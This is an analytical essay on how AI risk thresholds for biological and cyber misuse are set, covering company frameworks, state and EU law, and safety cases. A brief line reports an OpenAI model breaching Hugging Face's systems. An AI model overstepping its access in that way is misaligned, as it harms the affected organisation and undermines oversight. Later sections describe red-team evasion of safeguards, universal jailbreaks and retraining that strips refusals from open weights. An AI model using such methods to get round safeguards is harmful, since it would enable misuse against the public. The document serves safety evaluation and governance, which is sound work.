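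The baseline risk also exceeds the British limit even without AI. If regulators applied the limit to the total risk, every model would fail, including one with no biological capabilities, and withdrawing them all would not bring the risk below the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the increase in risk that AI causes when a danger already exists without it. Like IAPS, they want this increase stated in absolute terms.

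But if the limit on added risk were one in a million, a model could raise the risk by only 0.07% relative to Righetti's baseline, and a trial like Active Site's would need about a billion volunteers to detect a rise that small. A regulator who required a trial to prove that the model was within the limit would again, in effect, be banning it.

Regulators would also have to decide how to divide up the allowed risk. For rocket launches, American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. With AI, the risks to add up would be those from different releases and companies.

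Besides copying a number, a regulator can base one on the risks people already accept, such as driving, or on weighing costs against benefits. The shipping industry did the latter. It calculated aviation's benefit per expected death, measured by airlines' revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance made with its model.

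### From a risk limit to a capability limit

AI companies and governments already use two other kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds are based on how much computation was used to train a model, which is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Capability thresholds are based on what the model can do, which is a better guide, but the danger also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

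Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds have advantages over both. Risk thresholds concern the harm itself, so a company doesn't hold back a harmless model because it resembles a dangerous one. A limit in expected deaths can apply equally to biological and cyber risks, whereas a company that writes separate capability thresholds for each may tolerate far more risk in one area without noticing. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The limit can stay the same when technology changes, because it doesn't specify which safeguards to use.

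The main objection is again that nobody can estimate the risks well, partly because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about terrorists. A limit can also make the estimates worse, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low figure. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily bring the total below the limit. But a company could still choose assessors who are optimistic about every step.

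They advise setting risk thresholds, using them to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Risk estimates may also inform decisions directly, as one consideration among several.

Righetti's figures show how this might work. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, or about 2,500 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that a model affects only the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work, which Righetti puts at 1%. Each extra percentage point means another 200,000 people can do it. If 26% of them avoid being stopped, 0.03 per million try each year and a fifth of the attempts start an epidemic, each extra point raises the yearly chance by about 0.03 percentage points. The added risk therefore reaches the limit when about 4.2% of graduates can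 do the work. A trial with around 380 people per group, five times the size of Active Site's, could detect a rise from 1% to 4.2%.

The answer looks usable until we vary the least certain input, the number of capable graduates who would try, across Righetti's 90% range.

| Capable graduates who would try each year | Success rate at which the limit is reached |
|---|---|
| 0.003 per million | 33% |
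| 0.03 per million | 4.2% |
| 0.3 per million | 1.3% |

At the top of the table, a model could turn a third of all science graduates into capable virus-makers without breaking the limit, while at the bottom almost any measurable help would break it. A capability threshold therefore leaves the uncertainty about risk in place, but people argue about the uncertain inputs only once, when they choose the threshold. They can then test each new model against something measurable.

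### Doubts about the comparison with nuclear power and aviation

In February 2025, the British AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries at a summit in Paris. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the discussion. Some participants doubted that AI could have risk limits like those in the older industries, because AI systems are new, keep changing and have too many uses for anyone to foresee all the risks. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

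History partly supports the reply. The first large study of reactor risk, in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew part of its endorsement four years later. But the study also found that small faults and human error contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with small faults and human error.

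However, reactor engineers could measure how often a pump or valve fails and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can take a modern AI model apart into components with known failure rates, and proposes estimating probabilities only within broad bands, such as a factor of ten. Estimates that broad can still place Righetti's baseline above the British limit, but they cannot show a rise from 0.15% to 0.1575%. The risk of biological attack is harder still to estimate, because much of the uncertainty is about how many people would attack, which engineering data would not resolve.

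Participants in Paris also warned that a precise number can hide the value judgements behind it. For example, changing the exponent a from 1 to 2 makes the extended British limit 200 times stricter for an event that kills 10,000 people, and no measurement can determine which value is right.

A larger group of experts had similar doubts. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 people from government, companies, universities and civil society rated statements in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

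| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay under a limit | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a system | 1.22 |
| Other industries' limits may not suit AI | 0.82 |
| Other industries' limits should help justify those for AI | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
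| Companies should not treat risk thresholds as a strict rule | 0.00 |

The experts gave only moderate support to using risk thresholds indirectly, as a basis for capability thresholds, though Koessler and colleagues consider this the most important use. They gave much more support to using risk estimates directly in decisions. That is odd, because unreliable estimates, which they had complained about, affect direct use most. Respondents from companies were the least keen on the indirect use, giving it an average of −0.08, against 0.70 for everyone else.

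The average score of exactly zero for a strict rule could mean that most respondents had no view or that supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may therefore have implied that thresholds are.

### Putting a figure on cyberattack

The non-profit SaferAI has gone furthest in developing a method for the estimates that risk thresholds need. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

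1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm.
3. Estimate these factors without AI.
4. Choose indicators that researchers can measure, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the answers, with their uncertainty, into an estimate of the total risk.

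SaferAI has built nine such models of cyberattack. Questioning nine experts about one of them took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so SaferAI used language models to estimate the rest. On the one scenario that both the experts and the language models estimated, their probabilities were reasonably close, but the language models were more conservative about the number of attackers and the damage. Those two factors matter as much to expected harm as the probabilities do.

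Anterola and colleagues use the same structure to ask how much harm a model would add under different kinds of access. Their example is a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind they assume how many extra attacks AI would cause and how often those would succeed. For stolen passwords, for instance, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts, and $10,000 of harm from each success:

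80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

All ten kinds together come to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online.

| Who can use the model | Added harm, $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, who can also download the weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
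| Anyone, online, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Apart from the baseline, nearly all the inputs are the paper's own assumptions, as it states. The split among the ten kinds of attack was chosen to add up to $500 billion. The effects of filters and vetting are also guesses. If vetting let through a little over three times as much misuse as the paper assumes, the central figure for vetted customers would pass $1 billion.

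Anterola and colleagues use that $1 billion as their threshold for too much harm. It comes from a California law about damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as an order of magnitude. Safeguards would have to remove 98.5% of the exposure to bring it from $67.9 billion down to $1 billion.

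They firmly defend only one conclusion, that open online access exceeds the yardstick at every baseline in the range. Their total leaves out AI's help to defenders, which is probably greatest against common crimes such as fraudulent emails. But the conclusion would still hold if defenders cancelled all the added harm from those crimes, because $18.25 billion would remain, or about $3.7 billion with the lowest baseline. The total also omits some harm. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 80 million password attacks from 10% to 12%, that would add $16 billion.

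The range covers only the baseline, but the assumed growth in attacks is just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues assume 10–20% more attacks of most of the important kinds. At the central baseline, the total would fall below $1 billion if the true growth were about 0.15–0.3%. Growth that small seems unlikely for a very capable model, so the conclusion is probably right, but we learn little from it about AI in particular. If cybercrime costs $500 billion, any technology that raises it by more than 0.2% exceeds the $1 billion threshold, and cheap email and digital currencies may well have done so.

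A more serious problem is that the estimated total harm barely depends on the capability that the companies' cyber thresholds address. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in six of ten attempts, and the calculation uses this result to set its success rate against large companies. But a model that failed all ten attempts would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, because most of it comes from low-skill crime that doesn't require that ability.

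Anterola and colleagues propose a practical trigger that doesn't use dollar figures. Developers would add safeguards as soon as a model can complete the whole simulated break-in at a fixed computing budget. The budget must be fixed because models got further with more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. No model before 2026 had completed the simulation, so the first success marks a real change and is easy for outsiders to check. But a model just below this trigger would exceed the $1 billion yardstick fifty times over, so the capability threshold doesn't meet Koessler and colleagues' aim of keeping harm under the risk threshold.

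Another weakness of the trigger is that one lucky attempt can set it off. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the kind of interval they use, a single success in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25%.

### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attack but decline to put numbers in it. For a sophisticated biological attack, nobody can check any of the three factors against real cases, whereas data on cybercrime will eventually show that a bad estimate is wrong.

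They also looked for a test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated break-in. It would have to be hard enough to distinguish between current models, validated by people outside the company, and broad enough to cover a whole attack. No existing test meets all three requirements. The virology questions cover only one stage of an attack. Anthropic's trials with written plans come closest to covering a whole attack, but outsiders can't repeat them.

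Righetti faced the same lack of data and gave numbers anyway. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the numbers serve different purposes. A government can conclude from a range of 0.02% to 1.4% that the risk deserves money and attention, but such a range is a poor basis for a trigger that an auditor must apply to a particular model, as the thresholds between 1.3% and 33% in the earlier example show.

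Anterola and colleagues describe what a limit should eventually look like, but don't set one. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their answers. The trigger would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a set ratio. If that ratio were a doubling, a one-in-ten chance that AI doubles an attacker's chance of success would be enough. The gains would have to come mainly from the practical stages, not from planning.

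Using the 90th percentile puts some of the burden of uncertainty on the developer, because an imprecise estimate can reach the trigger when a precise one with the same median would not. The Active Site trial covered only part of the laboratory work, but it illustrates how close the result could be to the trigger. If the uncertainty in Hong and colleagues' estimates is roughly lognormal, the 90th percentile is about 2.1 for a typical task, which is above the trigger, and just under 2.0 for the core sequence.

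A doubling is also a relative measure, which Koessler and colleagues advise against. On Righetti's baseline, a model that doubled every lone attacker's chance of success would add 3,750 expected deaths a year. If his estimate is ten times too high, the same doubling would add 375, but the trigger would apply equally in both cases.

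## Setting limits on capabilities: what companies and laws require

There is no agreed figure for biological risk, so AI companies use thresholds that describe capabilities in words. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, they committed to define the point at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Twelve companies have since published frameworks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted nine that include capability thresholds and eight that include conditions for halting development, according to Anterola and colleagues.

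A company can usually still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum separates the question of whether a model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards from the question of whether it is safe enough to release with them, and the answer to both can be yes.

### The wording of the thresholds

The table compares biological thresholds from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic abbreviates its two levels as CB-1 and CB-2.

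| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading universities | Develop and use a new weapon with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 | The model replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
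| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known threats | "Meaningful" help |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make a dangerous agent without human intervention | The model enables it |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Carry out the company's reference scenarios | Enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" |
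| Meta, high and critical | Attackers in Meta's threat scenarios | Carry out a catastrophic scenario | High: "significant uplift"; critical: the model "uniquely" enables it |
| xAI | Anyone who asks | Get answers to restricted questions on biology and chemistry | The model answers at least 1 in 20 |

None of these thresholds includes the probability of an attack, and most depend on a word such as "significant" or "meaningful". For CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The policy doesn't specify how large an increase counts as significant, so careful readers could apply very different limits. On Righetti's baseline, a model just under the limit could add almost 3,750 expected deaths a year if "significantly" means a doubling, or almost 188 if it means a 5% increase.

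Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds also don't account for how many people could use a model. A model that a company keeps for its own staff would cross them at the same level of capability as one with a billion users. The companies can consider the number of users later, when they choose safeguards.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the expected-harm formula, but it is ambiguous. "Expected harm at severe scale" could mean that the average added harm must itself be severe, which would exclude many small effects on rare catastrophes. A 5% rise in the chance of an epidemic might not qualify, because it adds an average of 188 deaths a year. The phrase could also mean any added risk of an event that would be severe if it happened, which would include that 5% rise and nearly all other small effects on rare catastrophes.

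According to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Meta sorts models into three risk levels. It releases a model that gives no significant uplift, withholds one that does, and stops developing one that "uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario. The middle level partly answers the earlier objection that two equally dangerous models could each escape the uniqueness test, because Meta would still withhold both if they gave significant uplift. However, if Meta measures uplift against other companies' latest models, the baseline can still rise as those models improve.

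xAI's limit is the only one with a number, but the number measures how often the model refuses. A weak model that answers every question would fail the test while helping nobody, and a very capable one that answers 4% of restricted questions would pass. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who asked 14 times would have a better than even chance. Refusals of the same question probably aren't independent, so the real figure could be lower, or higher for a user who is good at rephrasing. Either way, the limit is easy to check but says little about risk.

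Three other developers in the comparison, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no public safety framework that the Institute could find.

### Acting when a developer cannot rule out a threshold

Companies have added safeguards when they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. The table lists the main decisions, including three judgements that a model had not reached a particular threshold.

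| Model | Date | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Treated as having reached CB-1, provisionally and as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High in biology, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Treated as High in biology without "definitive evidence" |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Had not reached Google DeepMind's biological threshold |
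| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | CB-1 safeguards kept; CB-2 not reached |
| Astra | August 2026 | Critical cyber capability not ruled out |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1 reached; CB-2 not reached |

Claude Opus 4's result in the trial with written plans was too close to Anthropic's limit for the company to rule out the danger, so it applied what it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections.

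The rule shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 4.2% of science graduates being able to make a virus with the model's help, the figure from the earlier example, and tests 380 graduates. The table shows what the company would do if it acted only when the whole 95% confidence interval was above the threshold, and what it would do if it acted unless the whole interval was below.

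| Graduates who succeed | Company that waits for proof of danger | Company that must rule danger out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer (up to 2.1%) | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 9 to 24 (2.4–6.3%) | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 25 or more (6.6% and up) | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The two companies differ only in the middle row, where the trial is inconclusive. A smaller trial makes more results inconclusive. With 77 people in the AI group, as in Active Site's trial, even zero successes would leave the upper end of the interval at 4.7%, so the company could never rule the threshold out. The second rule has a considerable advantage because a company that has to rule out danger gains from running large studies, while one that waits for proof gains from running small, weak ones.

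Another argument for it is that testers can easily underestimate a model. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to get results from it. A poor result may therefore mean only that the testers didn't find the best method.

Taken literally, the rule would require safeguards for every model, since no test can completely rule out a dangerous capability. Companies must therefore have some probability in mind below which they consider a capability threshold ruled out, but their frameworks don't state it. If that probability is 5%, a safeguard that would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model is worthwhile in expectation at that point only if its downsides are less than a twentieth of the harm. This condition is easy to meet when the harm would be catastrophic and the safeguard is a filter with small downsides,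 but much harder to meet when the response is to halt development.

The rule also stops distinguishing between models as they improve. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research. It found in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those judgements alone, Anthropic published the kind of report on the risk of sabotage by its own models that it would have needed to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. Something similar has happened with its biological safeguards, because once a company applies them to every powerful model, people argue about the next threshold instead.

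### Astra and OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI applied the same rule outside biology in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. A model reaches the critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI was following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025. Without waiting for a final decision, the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

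Less than a month later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had shown the model did meet the threshold. So the early precaution was justified in this case, and a company that waited for proof would have spent those weeks working under weaker security. One case can't show how often such precautions prove unnecessary. For the biological decisions of 2025, no comparable test has settled whether the models had crossed the threshold.

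Acting early also has a downside. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal. The rewrite also followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by another OpenAI model. But when OpenAI placed Astra at the critical level, its announcement linked to the April 2025 version. The company doesn't appear to have published a replacement by late November 2026, so the wording in the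 table still seems to apply.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its thresholds. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the "cannot rule out" rule does, and like that rule it is incomplete unless someone states how much risk is acceptable.

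### When the developer interprets the words

The rule covers uncertainty about a model, but it gives no guidance when people are unsure what the threshold means. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.7. In the model's system card, which Anterola and colleagues quote, the company wrote of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", but it kept the CB-1 safeguards.

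CB-2 was harder to apply. At the time, it covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such teams significant help. But it argued that this reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not passed CB-2. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May 2026.

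| | CB-2 before May 2026 | CB-2 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help | "Significantly help" attackers | Replace scarce specialists who are now the main barrier |
| Damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new version is stricter because it covers less-damaging weapons, but more lenient because a model must now replace a leading specialist rather than merely help. It is hard to judge how these changes together affect which models would cross the threshold.

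Anthropic's complaint about the old wording was reasonable, because any good research tool gives an expert team significant help, including tools that nobody considers dangerous. Read literally, the threshold would soon have covered almost every capable model. The new wording is more precise because it specifies the team, the specialists it would otherwise need and the 2023 models used for comparison. Yet a company isn't much constrained by a threshold that it can reinterpret, and then rewrite, when its models reach the literal wording. The change would be more reassuring if an outside body had approved it, or if Anthropic had made it before a model met the old description.

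Anthropic resolved its doubts about CB-1 by adding safeguards, and its doubts about CB-2 by deciding that the literal reading was wrong. Both decisions may have been correct, but the second shows how a developer can avoid having to rule out danger by narrowing what counts as dangerous.

The companies also appoint the people who make these judgements. Under OpenAI's framework, test scores inform a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders may reject, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the added risk small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision.

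Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report. A decision about CB-1 or CB-2 doesn't by itself require one, though Anthropic aims to make such reviews normal practice. Its reports must also state the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even if the company believes its own contribution is small. This helps readers assess small effects, because they can see the total risk to which each company says it adds little.

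A missing threshold can matter as much as a vague one. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network break-in in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High in cyber capability, added safeguards and offered a form of access for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview completed the break-in in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its thresholds in February. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the more capable model triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy. The policy allows Anthropic to take precautions anyway, but no published rule required it to.

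### Looking for a stated risk tolerance

In December 2025, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion was whether the company had set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a hypothetical company might accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an attack killing more than 1,000 people.

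SaferAI scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using methods already in use in the industry. Such a company would still have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

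SaferAI gives two reasons for wanting an explicit tolerance. Without one, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily challenge a figure that nobody has written down. A written figure also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. The change to CB-2 illustrates the second point, since readers can't tell whether the new wording permits more risk or less, as they could have if both versions had included a probability.

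SaferAI assessed what the documents commit companies to do, and a company may do more or less than it promises, so the low scores don't show that the companies act carelessly. The scoring also involved judgement and rewarded the presence of a commitment more than its quality. A company could raise its score by publishing a probability it has no good way to estimate. But SaferAI also objects to the lack of measurable qualitative conditions, which companies could supply without estimating any probability, for example by naming a test, setting a passing score and committing to act on the result.

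The assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The company now publishes regular reports that it says quantify the risk from its deployed models. But it no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, because it considers the science too immature. An estimate of current risk is valuable, but it doesn't establish how much risk would be too much.

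### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. According to Anterola and colleagues, both cover risks that "materially" contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the harm must arise from a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than the ones companies use.

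| Source | Size of harm |
|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Britain's National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds in damage |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

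A low threshold for harm brings more events within the law. If attacks ten times as deadly are a tenth as likely, an attack that kills at least 50 people is 100 times as likely as one that kills at least 5,000. A model could therefore have a negligible effect on the risk of an epidemic and still matter under SB 53 because it helps with smaller attacks. Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats instead of adopting California's definition. The company deals with SB 53 in separate documents.

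The statutory figures apply to the size of the harm but not its probability, so they don't establish what rise in risk a developer may ignore. The closest thing to a test is the word "materially". If a model raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 5%, about one epidemic in 21 would not have happened without it. The attackers may have used the model in all 21, and nobody could tell which one it caused. The two statutory figures don't determine whether the model contributed materially to each of them, to one or to none.

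SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. A company whose model has a small or uncertain effect must therefore do whatever its own framework prescribes. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, though SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Companies have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a regulator can more easily prove that a company skipped a named test than that it misapplied the word "significant". The fine is also small compared with the expected harm, since 188 expected deaths a year, valued at $8.75 million each, come to about $1.6 billion. Publicity and the threat of stricter laws may do more than the fine to make companies follow their frameworks.

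The European Union asks for more detail. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code requires developers to set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, explain how those thresholds guide decisions, and include safety margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that might fail.

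A threshold can be measurable without stating the probability of an attack. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 answers is measurable, but it would be hard to justify as a measure of acceptable risk, which the code also requires. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe the danger better, but the Institute judged that the 2025 versions didn't clearly correspond to particular tests. The companies may meet the European requirement through separate documents, as OpenAI does with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

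For a model with an uncertain effect, the safety margin is the most important part of the code. Suppose a developer will accept a success rate of at most 4.2% and sets a margin of half, so that it adds safeguards at 2.1%. If ten of the 380 graduates in a trial succeed, or 2.6%, the developer must add safeguards even though its best estimate is well below the 4.2% limit. The "cannot rule out" rule would also require safeguards in this case, since the trial can't exclude a rate of 4.2%. But a margin requires the developer to write down, before it sees the result, how much doubt it will tolerate.

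## Deciding on a release: safeguards, benefits and a worked example

Whether a model is worth releasing also depends on how much of the danger its safeguards remove and how much good it does, both of which are hard to estimate.

### Safeguards as a multiplier

Safeguards reduce expected harm by making a model's dangerous abilities harder to reach. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a single multiplier, s:

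added harm = s × added harm if anyone can use the model online

In their cyber example, they assume that s is about 0.58 with safety filters, about 0.005 if only vetted customers have access, and 2 if anyone can download the weights. With downloadable weights, s can exceed 1 because people can copy the model, retrain it, strip out its safety training and build it into automated tools.

Using one multiplier for all attackers hides the differences between them. In Righetti's scenario with AI help, biologists with doctorates account for about an eighth of the added attacks. Suppose filters stop half of the added attacks by these biologists and 95% of those by everyone else. The filters then remove 89% of the added risk, and the biologists account for nearly three-fifths of what is left. A developer that tests its filters only against novices would miss most of the remaining risk.

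A developer also cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. Suppose it discovers after release that its model adds 750 expected deaths a year. If it runs the model as an online service and closes access within a month, the mistake causes about 63 expected deaths. If it has published the weights, the model adds 750 expected deaths every year for as long as attackers find it useful, or 3,750 over five years. Built-in refusals offer little protection, because retraining has already removed them from open models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The review also describes a way of altering the weights of genomic models that makes such retraining less effective.

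Specialised biological models, which predict or design proteins and genomes, can't refuse harmful requests because they can't detect a user's intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 AI-enabled biological tools. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

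### From red-team results to remaining risk

A refusal rate alone is not enough to show that safeguards work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. Once the model can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the danger under control.

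Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for an imaginary developer that aims to show its model adds less than a set amount of expected harm a year. The central idea is to measure safeguards by how much time they add to an attacker's work.

1. Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered.
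2. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain the answers. The developer records how long each member takes. It doesn't ban their accounts, but adds the time that a ban would have cost them, which a separate team measures.
3. Experts estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of time, first with no AI model and then with an unsafeguarded one.
4. The developer adds the red team's evasion time to the time needed with the unsafeguarded model.
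5. Experts estimate how long attackers would be willing to keep going, which determines how many would give up.

The risk in each situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average harm from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they will spend. This is the earlier formula N × P × h, with P averaged over patient and impatient attackers. The model's added risk is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model. (The printed formula for the case with no model contains the curve for the unsafeguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

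Righetti estimates that half of attackers give up each time the time required doubles. For example, suppose an attack takes 12 months without AI and three months with a model without safeguards, and that everyone who doesn't give up succeeds.

| Time spent evading safeguards | Total time | Share who last, of those willing to spend a month | Added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 33% | 0% |
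| 1 month | 4 months | 25% | 33% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 17% | 67% |
| 6 months | 9 months | 11% | 89% |
| 9 months | 12 months | 8% | 100% |

If getting past the safeguards takes nine months, the model saves no time and adds no risk. The first month of delay helps most, removing a third of the added risk, while the last three together remove a ninth. Safeguards can therefore be well worth having even if a determined person eventually gets past them.

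The greatest threat to the estimate is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request answered. Once one person finds it, everyone else can copy it, and the evasion time falls to almost nothing for all attackers at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, and the developer fixes any serious weakness within a month or, as a last resort, restricts access. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak appears, because attackers need time to use it. That figure depends on invented inputs, and an attack that needed only a few answers would leave no time to react.

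The method also assumes that AI affects only how long an attack takes, and that the number of attempts stays fixed. Nearly half of the increase in Righetti's scenario comes from more people trying, so holding that number fixed could make the result far too low. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and say that developers can compensate with cautious inputs. But too much caution leads to repeated false alarms, which burden companies without improving safety.

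The safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000. It requires a separate argument that the model doesn't give dangerous help to anyone else, and that argument will be harder to make as models start to replace experts.

### What refusal costs

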